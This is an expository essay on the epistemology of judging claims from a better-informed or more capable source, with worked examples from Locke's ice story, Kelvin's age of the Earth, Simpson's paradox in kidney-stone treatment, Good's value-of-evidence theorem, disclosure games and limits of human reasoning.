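# The limits of reason in judging claims from a superior source

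## What it means to judge a source that knows or reasons better

People often have to decide whether to believe someone who knows far more or reasons far better than they do. A patient faces this decision with a surgeon, a juror with a forensic chemist, and a religious believer with a text she takes to come from God. These are cases of one problem in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. In this report, the judge is the person who must accept or refuse a claim, and the superior source is the person, being or system that makes it. The superior source knows much more than the judge, reasons much better, or both.

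The English philosopher John Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, tells of a Dutch ambassador who described Holland to the king of Siam (now Thailand). The ambassador said that water there sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

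The king had grounds for this, since all the water he had ever seen was liquid. Locke tells the story to show that one report can deserve different amounts of belief from different hearers. Someone who sees a man walking on ice knows that it happens. An Englishman who only hears of it will readily believe it, because it fits what he knows of hard winters. A hearer from the tropics has only the witnesses' word, and Locke thought that even a completely trustworthy witness could hardly persuade someone whose experience had always contradicted the report.

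The Scottish philosopher David Hume later turned the king into an Indian prince and wrote that the prince "reasoned justly". The philosopher John Earman grants that the prince was right to be suspicious but denies that he could rule ice out. Steam turns to water as it cools and molten metal hardens, and a prince in a hot country could have seen both. Those analogies give ice a small probability, which strong enough testimony could have raised. Earman's verdict seems fairer than Hume's for the king of Siam too, who was right to doubt the reports of ice but too sure they were false. But even a king who merely thought ice very unlikely would have favored the wrong conclusion.

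Readers side with the ambassador because they already know about ice, and the example has long relied on that. Thomas More used a similar example in the sixteenth century, in which an Indian who has never left his country or seen a white person concludes that whiteness is against human nature and that anyone who reports it is lying. He wanted to defend reports of miracles against people who dismissed them as contrary to nature. *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998) traces the example through that dispute, in which early critics of Hume objected that miracles were no more contrary to experience than ice was to the prince. But a traveller who had invented his story could make the same speech as the ambassador, and the king's evidence would look much the same.

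### Valid arguments and true conclusions

Put simply, the king's argument is that an elephant cannot walk on a liquid and water is always liquid, so an elephant cannot walk on water. This argument is valid, which means that its conclusion must be true if its premises (the statements it starts from) are true. A sound argument is a valid argument whose premises are all true. The king's argument is not sound, because water is not always liquid. An example of a sound argument is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd and 7 is a prime number greater than 2, so 7 is odd.

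The king had inferred his false premise from a lifetime of seeing water in a hot country, and facts he lacked would have overturned it.

A flaw in an argument does not make its conclusion false. "All birds can fly; sparrows are birds; therefore sparrows can fly" is valid but unsound, because penguins are birds that cannot fly, yet its conclusion is true. So a judge who catches a mistake in a superior source's argument has lost one reason to accept the claim but has not yet found a reason to reject it. Much good reasoning also does not aim at validity. A doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever knows that a patient could have both without having measles. The judge of such an inference asks whether the premises are true and how strongly they support the conclusion.

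People sometimes sum all this up by calling reason "necessary but not sufficient". The phrase runs together three claims that need separate treatment.

A set of claims must be consistent to be true. If an engineer tells the judge on Monday that a bridge will hold a loaded lorry and on Tuesday that it will not, at least one of the statements is false, and the judge can see this without knowing any engineering. *Experts*, by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), applies the point to two specialists who openly contradict each other. A layperson may start out somewhat entitled to believe either of them, but she cannot be entitled, all things considered, to believe both. She cannot work out from the inconsistency alone which of them to stop believing.

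Another view is that reasoning is necessary for a judge to be entitled to accept a claim, though an entitled judge can still be mistaken. This view is much more open to dispute. Goldman discusses the philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a hearer is entitled by default to accept what other people tell her, before she has any evidence about them. He does not try to settle whether they are right. He argues only that what the hearer learns about the speaker can strengthen or destroy whatever entitlement she begins with. For example, a driver sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed may well be entitled to believe someone nearby who calls out the make and colour of each passing car. Then he opens his eyes and finds that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road. So even if Burge and Foley are right about the hearer's default entitlement, she has some reasoning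 to do once she encounters evidence like this.

The remaining claim is that consistency and good reasoning don't guarantee truth. The king had thought about his beliefs about water, Holland and the ambassador, and they were consistent with one another, but so are the events in a carefully plotted novel.

A belief can be true without any reasoning behind it. A courtier who believed in ice because he liked the ambassador's hat would have been right, while the king, who had thought about it, was wrong. Locke says that people who take their opinions from their party or their country would be better justified in tossing a coin. A coin toss will sometimes give the right answer, just as the courtier happened to be right about ice. But liking the hat would not help him judge whether the ambassador's next story was true.

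### Lacking facts and lacking ability

A judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways. One is an information gap, where the source has relevant facts that the judge lacks. The king of Siam was in this position. As Hume observed in a footnote that Earman quotes, no Indian could have had experience of what water does in a cold climate. The ambassador did not have to be cleverer than the king, and a winter in Holland would have corrected the king's mistake. Locke thought that nearly every opinion short of certain knowledge carries the same risk, since there may be evidence "behind, and yet unseen" that would outweigh everything a person has considered.

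A capacity gap exists when the source can draw, follow or check inferences that the judge cannot, even from the same facts. Locke also gives an example of this, though he used it to show that general maxims do not produce discoveries. He wrote that a man of good abilities could know all the axioms that mathematicians use, contemplate them as long as he pleased, and scarcely ever arrive at Pythagoras's theorem. The man misses the theorem even though it follows from things he already accepts. Elsewhere Locke describes people who have a proof in front of them but cannot keep their attention on a long chain of steps, so they glance over it and settle for whatever looks likely.

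A source can reason better than the person judging it even when both have the same facts. Suppose a beginner and a grandmaster look at the same chess position. Both can see every piece and know the rules. After a minute, the grandmaster says that White wins by giving up the queen, but the beginner cannot see why. If White does win, that follows from the rules and the position, which she already knows, so she lacks only the derivation. The grandmaster can show her the main line, and she can play it through. But he claimed that White wins against every defence, and to check that she would have to find Black's best reply at each turn, which she is bad at.

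Now suppose that the grandmaster arrived late and the beginner had watched from the first move. The board does not show whether White's king moved earlier in the game and returned to its square. If it did, White can no longer castle (move the king and rook together, usually to bring the king to safety). If White's best plan depends on castling, the grandmaster may recommend an illegal move, because even with his skill, he may be unable to work out the game's history from the position. The beginner can give him the missing fact in one sentence, but he cannot give her his skill that way.

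Superior sources in ordinary life usually have both an information advantage and a capacity advantage. Goldman defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skills to apply it successfully to new questions. The fund gives the expert more information than the layperson, and the skills give the expert more capacity. He also assumes that something will keep the layperson from catching up before she has to decide, which could be a lack of ability, time or money. A juror who could become a competent chemist in six years still has a capacity gap if the trial ends within days.

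Both disadvantages appear when a layperson tries to follow an expert's argument. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. He presumes that a large share of the premises in an expert's argument are esoteric. The layperson will also struggle to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, particularly when a rival expert denies that it does. She may therefore be unable to tell whether the argument is sound. In the worst cases she cannot even understand the evidence. Goldman does not think that every layperson is so badly off. Some of what an expert says falls outside the specialism, and a layperson may be able to check that part for herself, at once or later.

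### Judging the claim and judging the speaker

A claim can be judged by direct assessment, which examines the claim and the reasons for it, or by indirect assessment, which uses evidence about the reliability of whoever makes it. Indirect assessment may still be possible when the judge cannot examine the argument.

Locke describes two men who both correctly believe that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. One has followed the proof and seen the connection at each step. The other has not, but he has heard a reputable mathematician affirm the result and trusts him to tell the truth, especially in mathematics. A hidden error in the proof should worry both men, but only the first is in a position to find it. The second would do better to look for signs that the mathematician had become careless or dishonest.

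Goldman describes a similar case in which someone on the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. The hearer understands the words but has never considered whether the proposition is plausible. How much reason she has to believe it depends greatly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor she knows or a nine-year-old child, and she can find out which without doing any mathematics.

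Locke lists what the hearer should consider when judging testimony in general: the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, whether the parts of the account are consistent, and whether other witnesses contradict it. Most of these concern the witnesses, but checking the account for consistency involves a small amount of direct assessment, because the hearer has to examine what the witnesses said.

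Locke accepted only some kinds of reliance on other people. He counted testimony as one of the two proper grounds of probability (the other is agreement with one's own experience), yet he denied that the opinion of others was a true ground, and warned that relying on it would give men reason to be "Heathens in Japan" and "Lutherans in Sweden". He seems to have been distinguishing a witness who vouches for something he has observed or proved from a neighbour who merely holds a view. This distinction is easy enough to apply to a traveller or a geometer, but harder to apply to a source whose grounds the judge could not recognise if she saw them.

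The king of Siam used both methods in a single reply. He had believed the earlier stories because of the ambassador's character, which is indirect assessment. He then assessed the story about ice directly, by comparing it with his own experience of water, and took the conflict as proof that the ambassador was a liar. He might have concluded instead that the ambassador was mistaken or exaggerating. Scientists do something similar when they use their own opinions about a subject to estimate how much authority a colleague deserves. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whom Goldman discusses, calls this direct calibration. It works when the scientist's own opinions are good. Goldman's layperson cannot do this, or at least does not think that she can, because she knows that she lacks the expertise the subject requires. The king had seen water every day of his life and did not realize that he was a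 novice about it.

### Five positions on what the judge should do

Philosophers, and more recently computer scientists, have defended five main positions, some of which are compatible. For instance, a judge who studies a source's record is using her own reason, and she may defer to the source once she is satisfied with its record.

- The judge can keep reason as the final test and accept nothing that her own reason has not approved, a rule that Locke extended even to revelation, so that, as Shelley Weinberg, in *Locke's Natural and Religious Epistemology*, reads him, reason regulates every act of assent.
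- The judge can defer, which means believing a claim because the source holds it; in the strong form, called preemption, the source's view replaces her own reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh with them.
- The judge can assess the source instead of the claim, and let her confidence in what it tells her depend on the evidence that it is competent and honest.
- The judge can suspend judgement, neither accepting nor rejecting the claim, on the ground that a being so far above her may have reasons that she should not expect to see.
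- The judge can require the source to make its claims checkable, for example by breaking a proof into steps small enough for her to verify, or by defending its answer against an equally strong opponent while she listens.

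## How valid reasoning from incomplete information reaches false conclusions

A valid argument from true premises cannot have a false conclusion, so a person who reasons validly from correct facts and still ends up wrong must have relied on something besides those facts. Suppose a man sees his sister Anna board the 9:10 train, reads in the timetable that it arrives at 11:10, and concludes that she will arrive then. A tree falls on the line, and Anna is late. The man was right about the train and the timetable, but he also assumed that the train would run on time.

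One way to describe his mistake is that he gave a valid argument with the unstated premise that nothing would delay the train. That premise was false, so the argument was unsound. The other is that he drew a conclusion that was only likely, like the doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever, and once the tree fell, the timetable no longer supported it. Either way, rereading the timetable would not have revealed the problem.

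Logicians call deductive inference monotonic, which means that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. If every multiple of 6 is even and 18 is a multiple of 6, then 18 is even, whatever else we learn about it. Most everyday inference is defeasible, which means that new information, called a defeater, can remove a person's grounds for a conclusion even if everything she believed before was true. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished defeaters that give a reason to believe the opposite from defeaters that only break the link between the evidence and the conclusion. Suppose Anna's brother expects her on time because he has checked the timetable. If he learns that a fallen tree is blocking her route, he has a reason to think that she will be late. If he learns instead that he read last year's timetable, he only loses his reason to expect her on time.

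The same is true of probabilities. The chance that Anna arrives on time might be 95% given the timetable alone and 1% given the timetable and the tree. These figures do not contradict each other, because each is relative to different evidence, and the mathematics of probability does not settle which one her brother should act on. In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed the requirement of total evidence, under which a person should use all the evidence available to her. Schurz, in *The requirement of total evidence*, formulates it as a rule that a person should believe each claim to the degree that her whole evidence supports it. Under this rule, Anna's brother must take the tree into account once he has heard about it, but he cannot take into account a tree he has not heard about. Someone who lacks relevant information can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still be wrong.

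### Kelvin's age for the Earth

In the nineteenth century the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made a mistake of this kind about the age of the Earth. He assumed that the planet began as molten rock at a uniform temperature, solidified, and had been losing heat through its surface ever since. The outermost rock cools first, and as the cooled layer thickens, the temperature rises less steeply with depth. Under his assumptions, the time the Earth has been cooling can therefore be calculated from how steeply the temperature rises today.

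The geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter explain the method in *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (American Scientist, 2007) with the example of a roast turkey moved straight from the oven to a freezer. The outer centimetre cools in 5 minutes and the outer 2 centimetres in 20, because the time needed grows with the square of the depth. Someone who found the turkey later could work out when it went into the freezer by measuring how fast the temperature rises with depth beneath the skin.

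For a large body of uniform material, the formula is t = T² / (π × κ × G²), where t is the time since cooling began, T is the difference between the starting temperature and the surface temperature, G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth, and κ (the thermal diffusivity) measures how quickly temperature changes spread through the material. Kelvin took T to be about 3,900°C, from experiments on melting rock, and G to be about 36°C per kilometre, from measurements underground. Dividing T by G gives 108 kilometres, which squared is about 11,700 million square metres. With a diffusivity of 37 square metres a year, close to the value Kelvin used, the formula gives an age of about 100 million years. His measurements of G varied from place to place, and since G is squared, halving it makes the Earth four times as old. He therefore gave a range of 24 million to 400 million years.

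Kelvin also calculated that the Sun could have shone at its present rate for no more than 100 million years if its energy came from gravity, the only plausible source then known. England, Molnar and Richter think the agreement between this result and his first calculation must have strengthened his confidence. But nuclear fusion powers the Sun, so the second calculation was also wrong, for a different reason from the first.

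The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. When England, Molnar and Richter put modern measurements into Kelvin's formula, they still get only 24 million to 96 million years, so neither his arithmetic nor his data caused the error. He had assumed that the Earth was rigid, had the same physical properties throughout, and contained no undiscovered source of energy.

### The geologists' doubts and Perry's objection

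Many geologists wanted more time than Kelvin allowed, but few could follow his mathematics. In 1867 the Scottish geologist Andrew Ramsay told Kelvin that he could not assess the physicists' reasons for limiting geological time, just as Kelvin could not understand the geologists' reasons for extending it. Kelvin replied, "You can understand the physicists' reasoning perfectly if you give your mind to it."

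Two years later, in *Geological Reform*, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley (1869) defended the geologists without disputing Kelvin's calculations. He compared mathematics to a finely made mill and wrote that "what you get out depends upon what you put in". He pointed out that the argument from heat depended on the Earth being only a cooling mass that had lost heat at a uniform rate. Huxley suggested that chemical reactions deep underground might produce fresh heat, or that changes in the atmosphere might have altered the rate of cooling, and that either could make the calculation worthless.

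Huxley had said that geologists were wise not to disturb their foundations for the first passer-by who disliked the look of their house. Kelvin had some reason to be annoyed. In *Of Geological Dynamics* (1869), he asked who the passer-by was supposed to be, and whether geology was not a branch of physical science. Anyone can say that any calculation may be missing something, and a judge who always accepted this as a sufficient answer could never learn from a superior source. Huxley's objection was better because he named the premise he doubted and explained how the result would change if it were false. Understanding the premise took no advanced mathematics, and geologists had evidence about it. Many accepted that mountain ranges float on denser material below, as icebergs float on water, and this requires an interior that can flow.

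John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, turned the doubt into a calculation. When friends interested in geology asked him to criticize Kelvin's estimate, he used to tell them that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation". In 1894 he examined the assumptions instead. He tried to persuade Kelvin privately, failed, and published his objection in *Nature* in 1895.

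Perry proposed that heat moves more easily through the Earth's interior than through its outer layer. If the solid outer layer is only 50 kilometres thick and the material beneath it churns like a heated liquid, the churning keeps bringing hot material up to the base of the solid layer. The cooled layer then stops thickening, and the rise in temperature with depth stays steep near the surface. On these assumptions, Perry found that the measurements fitted any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. His objection was a link-breaking defeater because it showed that the temperatures Kelvin relied on could not rule out such an age, without showing that the Earth was that old.

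Kelvin thought he had good evidence against a fluid interior, since the tides showed that at least the outer 1,500 kilometres of the mantle (the thick layer of rock beneath the crust) were as rigid as steel. Perry answered that rock could be rigid over hours and still flow over millions of years. He reminded Kelvin of Kelvin's own demonstration with cobbler's wax, in which he floated corks on water, covered them with a layer of the wax and laid bullets on top. Nothing seemed to happen at first, but after a year the corks had risen through the wax and the bullets had sunk to the bottom.

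Kelvin's reply in Scientific American, *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, dealt mainly with another version of Perry's argument, in which rock conducts heat better as it gets hotter. Perry had assumed that conductivity increases by 75% for every 100°C. Kelvin cited experiments by Robert Weber that found practically no change in basalt and marble, and decreases of 19% to 44% in quartz, anhydrite and rock salt. The measurements supported Kelvin on conductivity, but they had no bearing on whether the interior could flow.

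Kelvin then revised his estimate after new experiments showed that a typical basalt melts below 1,200°C, far less than the 3,900°C he had used in the 1860s. Since the calculated age depends on the square of the starting temperature, this change alone would have cut his estimate from 100 million years to slightly less than 10 million. After allowing for the effect of pressure on melting, he arrived close to the 24 million years that the American geologist Clarence King had calculated. The better data moved his estimate further from the truth because he had kept the false assumption about the Earth's interior.

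Geologists found the smaller figure harder to accept. The newspaper report *Geological Time* (1895) describes an article in which Archibald Geikie complained that his fellow geologists had been ready to accept 100 million years, but physicists kept reducing the figure. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth*, Thomas Chamberlin (1899) attacked the premise that the Earth had begun as a white-hot liquid. He argued that if the planet had formed from falling meteorites, its early temperature would have depended on how often they fell. Frequent impacts would have melted it, but with enough time between impacts, the heat from each would have escaped before the next. Chamberlin, who called himself only an "understudent of physics", saw that nobody had worked out the rate.

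Neither Huxley nor Chamberlin identified the flaw that Perry found. But they were right not to accept Kelvin's limit, since his conclusion depended on all his premises and they had reason to think that some were guesses. Their doubts did not justify a figure of their own. Huxley thought that 100 million years might be enough, because it would let 100,000 feet of rock build up at only 1/83 of an inch a year. Kelvin was right to object to other geologists who had assumed unlimited time. England, Molnar and Richter add that the geologists' own estimates were as wrong as his, and often more so.

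Perry's argument did not persuade many people either. Biologists welcomed his conclusion but admitted that they could not understand how he had reached it. Radioactivity does heat the Earth from within, but including it would not have changed Kelvin's answer much. In 100 million years conduction can draw heat only from about the outermost 100 kilometres, and the radioactive rock there produces too little to make much difference. Many people today nevertheless believe that Kelvin went wrong because he did not know about radioactivity. A critic in 1895 who guessed that the Earth contained an unknown source of heat would have been right about the heat but mistaken about why Kelvin was wrong.

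### A missing variable in the treatment of kidney stones

A judge can also go wrong using only percentages. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%). Percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Success meant that after three months the stones had gone or had shrunk to less than 2 millimetres. A patient who saw only these totals would probably choose nephrolithotomy.

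*Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) shows what happens when the same patients are divided by stone size.

| | Open surgery | Percutaneous nephrolithotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the puncture for both small and large stones, but a lower rate overall. This happened because large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the open-surgery cases but only 23% of the puncture cases. If both groups had contained the same mix of stones as the 700 patients together, and each treatment had kept its success rate for each size, open surgery would have succeeded in 83% of cases and the puncture in 78%, the reverse of their actual overall rates.

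Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The totals are accurate, and the puncture did succeed more often among these patients. To conclude that it would be the better choice for a new patient, the judge must also assume that the two groups were alike in everything else that affects success. She cannot test this assumption from the totals, because the same totals could have come from groups whose stones were alike.

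Knowing about stone size may not be enough either. Doctors had not assigned the treatments at random, so the groups could have differed in age, general health or something that nobody recorded, and one of these might reverse the ranking again. The differences are also small enough that they could be partly due to chance. To decide how to divide the patients, the judge has to know something about what causes what, because the requirement of total evidence does not tell her to divide them by every variable she can find. Stone size is a sensible choice because it was fixed before treatment and affects the outcome. If she divided patients by how much of the stone remained a week after the operation, she would be comparing people whose treatments had already worked about equally well, and she could hide a real difference between the methods.

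### Why more evidence helps on average but can still mislead

Gathering evidence can be reasonable even though one more fact can point the wrong way. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, a person never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of the argument in a 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson. Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

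The proof is short. Write P(s) for the probability of a state of the world s, and U(a, s) for the value of doing act a in that state. If the person decides now, the best she can expect is

max over a of Σ P(s) U(a, s).

If she first observes which result e occurs, she can choose the best act for that result, so she can expect

Σ P(e) × [max over a of Σ P(s given e) U(a, s)].

The second quantity cannot be smaller than the first, because she could always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it. It is larger if some possible result would lead her to a better choice.

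For example, a buyer can pay £400 for a painting that is worth £1,000 if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake. She thinks the chances are even, so buying has an expected gain of £100: half the time she gains £600, and half the time she loses £400. A dealer with no stake in the sale then offers a free opinion, and she knows that he is right 80% of the time about both genuine paintings and fakes. If he calls it genuine, the probability that it is rises to 80%, and buying has an expected gain of £400. If he calls it a fake, the probability that it is genuine falls to 20%, and buying has an expected loss of £200, so she doesn't buy. He is equally likely to give either opinion, so her expected gain if she asks him first is £200, twice what it would be if she bought without asking.

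But there is a 10% chance that the painting is genuine and the dealer calls it a fake. The buyer then misses a £600 gain she would have made without asking. Her evidence is true, because the dealer did call the painting a fake, and she responds to it correctly. Good's theorem is about her expected result before the dealer speaks, averaged over everything he might say, so some of his answers can still leave her worse off.

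The conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls it "clearly false" when stated without restriction, and examines what the proof presupposes. One requirement is that looking must not change the thing in question. A cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may cause it to collapse. The person must also revise her beliefs in line with the probabilities and then choose the best act. The evidence need not be certain, since Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that only shifts her probabilities, as when she glimpses the colour of a cloth in poor light.

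The theorem's most important restriction for a judge with limited knowledge is that it uses her own probabilities. Suppose the dealer is right only 40% of the time but the buyer believes he is right 80% of the time. If she follows his advice over many such paintings, her average gain is zero, whereas she would have made £100 a painting by never asking him. Kelvin was in a similar position when he received the new melting temperatures. He gave almost no weight to the possibility that the Earth's interior flowed, so he took an accurate measurement as a reason to lower his estimate of the Earth's age.

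### When the source chooses what to disclose

A superior source with a preferred conclusion can also deliberately mislead the judge without lying. A company that sells instruments for the puncture operation could quote the totals of 83% and 78%, a surgeon who preferred open surgery could quote the figures for each size of stone, and both would be accurately reporting results from the same 700 patients.

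The judge therefore has to consider both whether what the source tells her is true and how the source chose it. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and shows her three of the tosses, all heads. She wants to know whether the coin is fair or lands heads 90% of the time. If he picked the three tosses at random, three heads are almost six times as likely with the biased coin (73%) as with the fair one (12.5%). If he looked at all ten and picked out three heads, she has learned almost nothing, because a fair coin gives at least three heads in ten tosses about 95% of the time. She should reason from the fact that he chose to show her three heads, and how much she can learn from it depends on how he chose.

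In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described conditions in which a judge can overcome a source's selective reporting by being suspicious of silence. Suppose a garage has inspected a used car and given it a mark from 1 to 4, each equally likely. The car is worth £1,000 per point. The seller can show the report or withhold it, but he cannot forge it. The buyer knows he has it, and she pays what she expects the car to be worth.

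If no seller showed the report, buyers would pay the average value, £2,500. A seller with a 4 would do better to show his report and get £4,000. Once buyers expect this, they know a car without a report can only be a 1, 2 or 3, and the price of such a car falls to £2,000. A seller with a 3 then gains by showing his report, which leaves only 1s and 2s and lowers the price to £1,500. The seller with a 2 then shows his. Anyone who still keeps quiet must have a 1, so the buyer pays £1,000 for that car and has learned the condition of every car. Economists call this process unravelling. It works even if the buyer knows nothing about engines, but she does need to know that the seller has a report.

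The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the buyer does not know whether a seller has a report. Suppose half of all sellers have never had their car inspected and cannot prove it, and their cars have the same range of quality as the rest. A seller with a bad report can now keep quiet and pass for one of them. Sellers with a 3 or a 4 still show their reports, while sellers with a 1 or a 2 hide theirs. Out of every eight cars, four were never inspected and are worth £2,500 on average, one is a hidden 1 and one is a hidden 2. These six cars are worth about £2,167 on average, so a careful buyer pays that much when she is shown no report. A seller with a 2 keeps quiet because his report would get him only £2,000.

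The careful buyer pays the right price on average, but she pays £2,167 for a car worth £1,000 whenever the silent seller is hiding a 1. Simpler rules work less well. If she assumes silent sellers have nothing to hide and pays £2,500, she loses an average of about £333 on each of their cars. If she treats silence as proof of a 1, she will offer £1,000 to honest sellers whose cars are worth £2,500 on average, and most of those sellers will refuse.

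The buyer does better if uninspected cars are rare. When only one seller in ten lacks a report, sellers with a 2 show theirs and only those with a 1 hide them, so a car with no report shown sells for about £1,460. But to work out these prices, the buyer needs to know how many sellers have reports. Someone judging a superior source often has no such figure, and may not even know what kinds of evidence the source could have. She can ask whether it is holding anything back, which at least forces a dishonest source to lie outright, but a "no" helps her only if she has some reason to trust it.

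## What a limited reasoner cannot do even with all the facts

Suppose the garage hands over every report it has and the buyer reads them all. She no longer lacks information, but she may still be unable to work out what the reports imply about the car. People who know every premise can miss the conclusion because they run out of time or memory, cannot tell the relevant cases apart, or cannot form a concept that the answer requires.

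### Running out of time and memory

Philosophers have often modelled knowledge in a way that rules out the buyer's difficulty. In the standard approach, set out by the logician Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, a person knows a claim if it is true in every situation that her information leaves open. Whatever follows from the claim is also true in those situations, so she knows that too. This property is called logical omniscience, and no real person has it. A logically omniscient beginner who had just learned the rules of chess would already know whether White can force a win.

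The philosopher Christopher Cherniak objected in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) that these ideal reasoners would have to outdo every possible computer. Alonzo Church had proved in 1936 that no step-by-step procedure can decide, for every argument in predicate logic (the logic of "all" and "some"), whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of what Church's proof meant for theories of rationality.

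Even when a procedure exists, it may take too long. Suppose a detective believes that Ann or Ben took a key, that Ben did not take it, that Carl knows about it if Ann took it, and that Carl does not know. These beliefs are built from three simple statements: Ann took the key, Ben took the key, and Carl knows. Each is true or false, so a truth table listing every combination has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rows. The beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes all four true. No row does, so at least one belief is false.

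Each additional simple statement doubles the number of rows in a truth table, so a table for n statements has 2ⁿ rows. Someone who checked one row a second without stopping would need 12 days for 20 statements and 34 years for 30.

Cherniak imagined a computer that checks a row in the time light takes to cross a proton, which comes to about 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second. He let it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe:

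20 billion years × 31.5 million seconds a year × 2.9 × 10²³ rows a second ≈ 1.8 × 10⁴¹ rows.

Since 2¹³⁷ is about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ and 2¹³⁸ is about 3.5 × 10⁴¹, the computer could finish the table for 137 independent statements but not for 138. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 147. Cherniak roughly estimates that an adult mind contains three million items, counting words, memories and skills as well as beliefs.

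Cherniak's calculation applies only to truth tables, and there are often quicker methods. The detective can reason that Ben did not take the key, so Ann did, and therefore Carl knows, which contradicts the detective's last belief. Computer programs use similar shortcuts to settle many problems with thousands of statements, although most computer scientists doubt that any method is fast for every large set. Cherniak showed that a judge cannot make sure her beliefs are consistent by checking every combination, but she may still find a contradiction some other way.

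A person can also miss a conclusion that takes only one step. Suppose a woman knows that grapefruit juice is dangerous with a certain drug and that her father takes that drug, but she buys him the juice because she never thinks of the two facts together. Cherniak (1983) criticized philosophers for idealizing memory and argued for a theory of minimal rationality, in which a rational person draws some of the useful conclusions from her beliefs but not all of them. A pharmacist could correct the woman's mistake without telling her anything new, just by asking what medicine her father takes.

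### Cases the judge cannot tell apart

A judge can also reason perfectly and still fail. Suppose a piano's owner and a tuner listen to the same string, which may be in tune, slightly flat, clearly flat or broken. The tuner can tell which, but the owner can't tell a slightly flat string from one that is in tune.

Economists describe this difference with information partitions. A partition sorts the possible states into groups, and the judge can tell only which group contains the true state.

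- **Owner:** {in tune, slightly flat}, {clearly flat}, {broken}
- **Tuner:** {in tune}, {slightly flat}, {clearly flat}, {broken}

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann used partitions to define knowledge. By his definition, a person knows something if it is true in every state she cannot tell apart from the actual one. When the string is in tune, the owner knows that it is not broken, but not that it is in tune. The definition makes her logically omniscient, so bad reasoning cannot cause her ignorance.

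Suppose she has to say, from listening alone, whether the string needs attention. She must give the same verdict when the string is in tune as when it is slightly flat, so any rule she follows will be wrong in one of those cases. If all four states are equally likely, she can be right at most 75% of the time. Tossing a coin whenever the string sounds fine would not raise this limit, because her chance of saying "yes" would still be the same in both cases.

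Good reasoning can help her choose which mistake to risk. Suppose that one in four of the strings that sound fine to her is slightly flat, that a visit from the tuner costs £80, and that a flat string at the concert would cost her £400 in refunds. If she never calls him when the string sounds fine, she loses £100 on average, so she does better to pay the £80. If she could hear as well as he does, she would call him only when the string was flat and would pay £20 on average. A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s implies that finer distinctions, like Good's free evidence, never make a person worse off on average if she uses them well.

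A tuner could tell a customer that a string is slightly flat, but this helps her only if he would say something else when it was in tune. If he wants the £80 fee and would call the string flat either way, she hears the same sentence in both cases and can't tell by ear whether it is true. An electronic tuner would let her check.

Real hearing does not always sort sounds into a partition. The owner may hear no difference between strings 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, but hear one between 1 and 3. She can then work out that 1 and 2 differ, because 2 sounds the same as 3 and 1 does not. Two cases are strictly indistinguishable to her only if no comparison she can make would separate them.

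A judge can have the same trouble with arguments. Consider this one:

1. Let a = b, where neither is zero.
2. Then a² = ab, so a² − b² = ab − b².
3. Factorizing gives (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
4. Dividing both sides by a − b gives a + b = b.
5. Since a = b, this means that 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

The mistake is in line 4, which divides by a − b, or zero. A student who misses this still knows something is wrong, because 2 does not equal 1. But if the same mistake led to a believable conclusion, she would have no such warning and would accept the proof as readily as a correct one.

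### Concepts a mind cannot form

Some philosophers think people could never reach certain answers with any amount of time or care, because human minds cannot form the necessary concepts. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they can never solve. A dog will never understand prime numbers, however patiently someone explains them, and humans are animals too, so their minds may have similar limits. Chomsky considers it a truism that human minds have such limits, as Boudry, Vlerick and Edis report in *The end of science* (2020).

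In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn tried to identify one of these mysteries. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. His example is a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could see water boil and wonder why, but it could not find the answer because it could never form the concept of an atom.

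McGinn thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. He assumes the brain has some natural property, which he calls P, that explains how it produces conscious experience, since otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. He argues that none of our ways of forming concepts could lead us to P.

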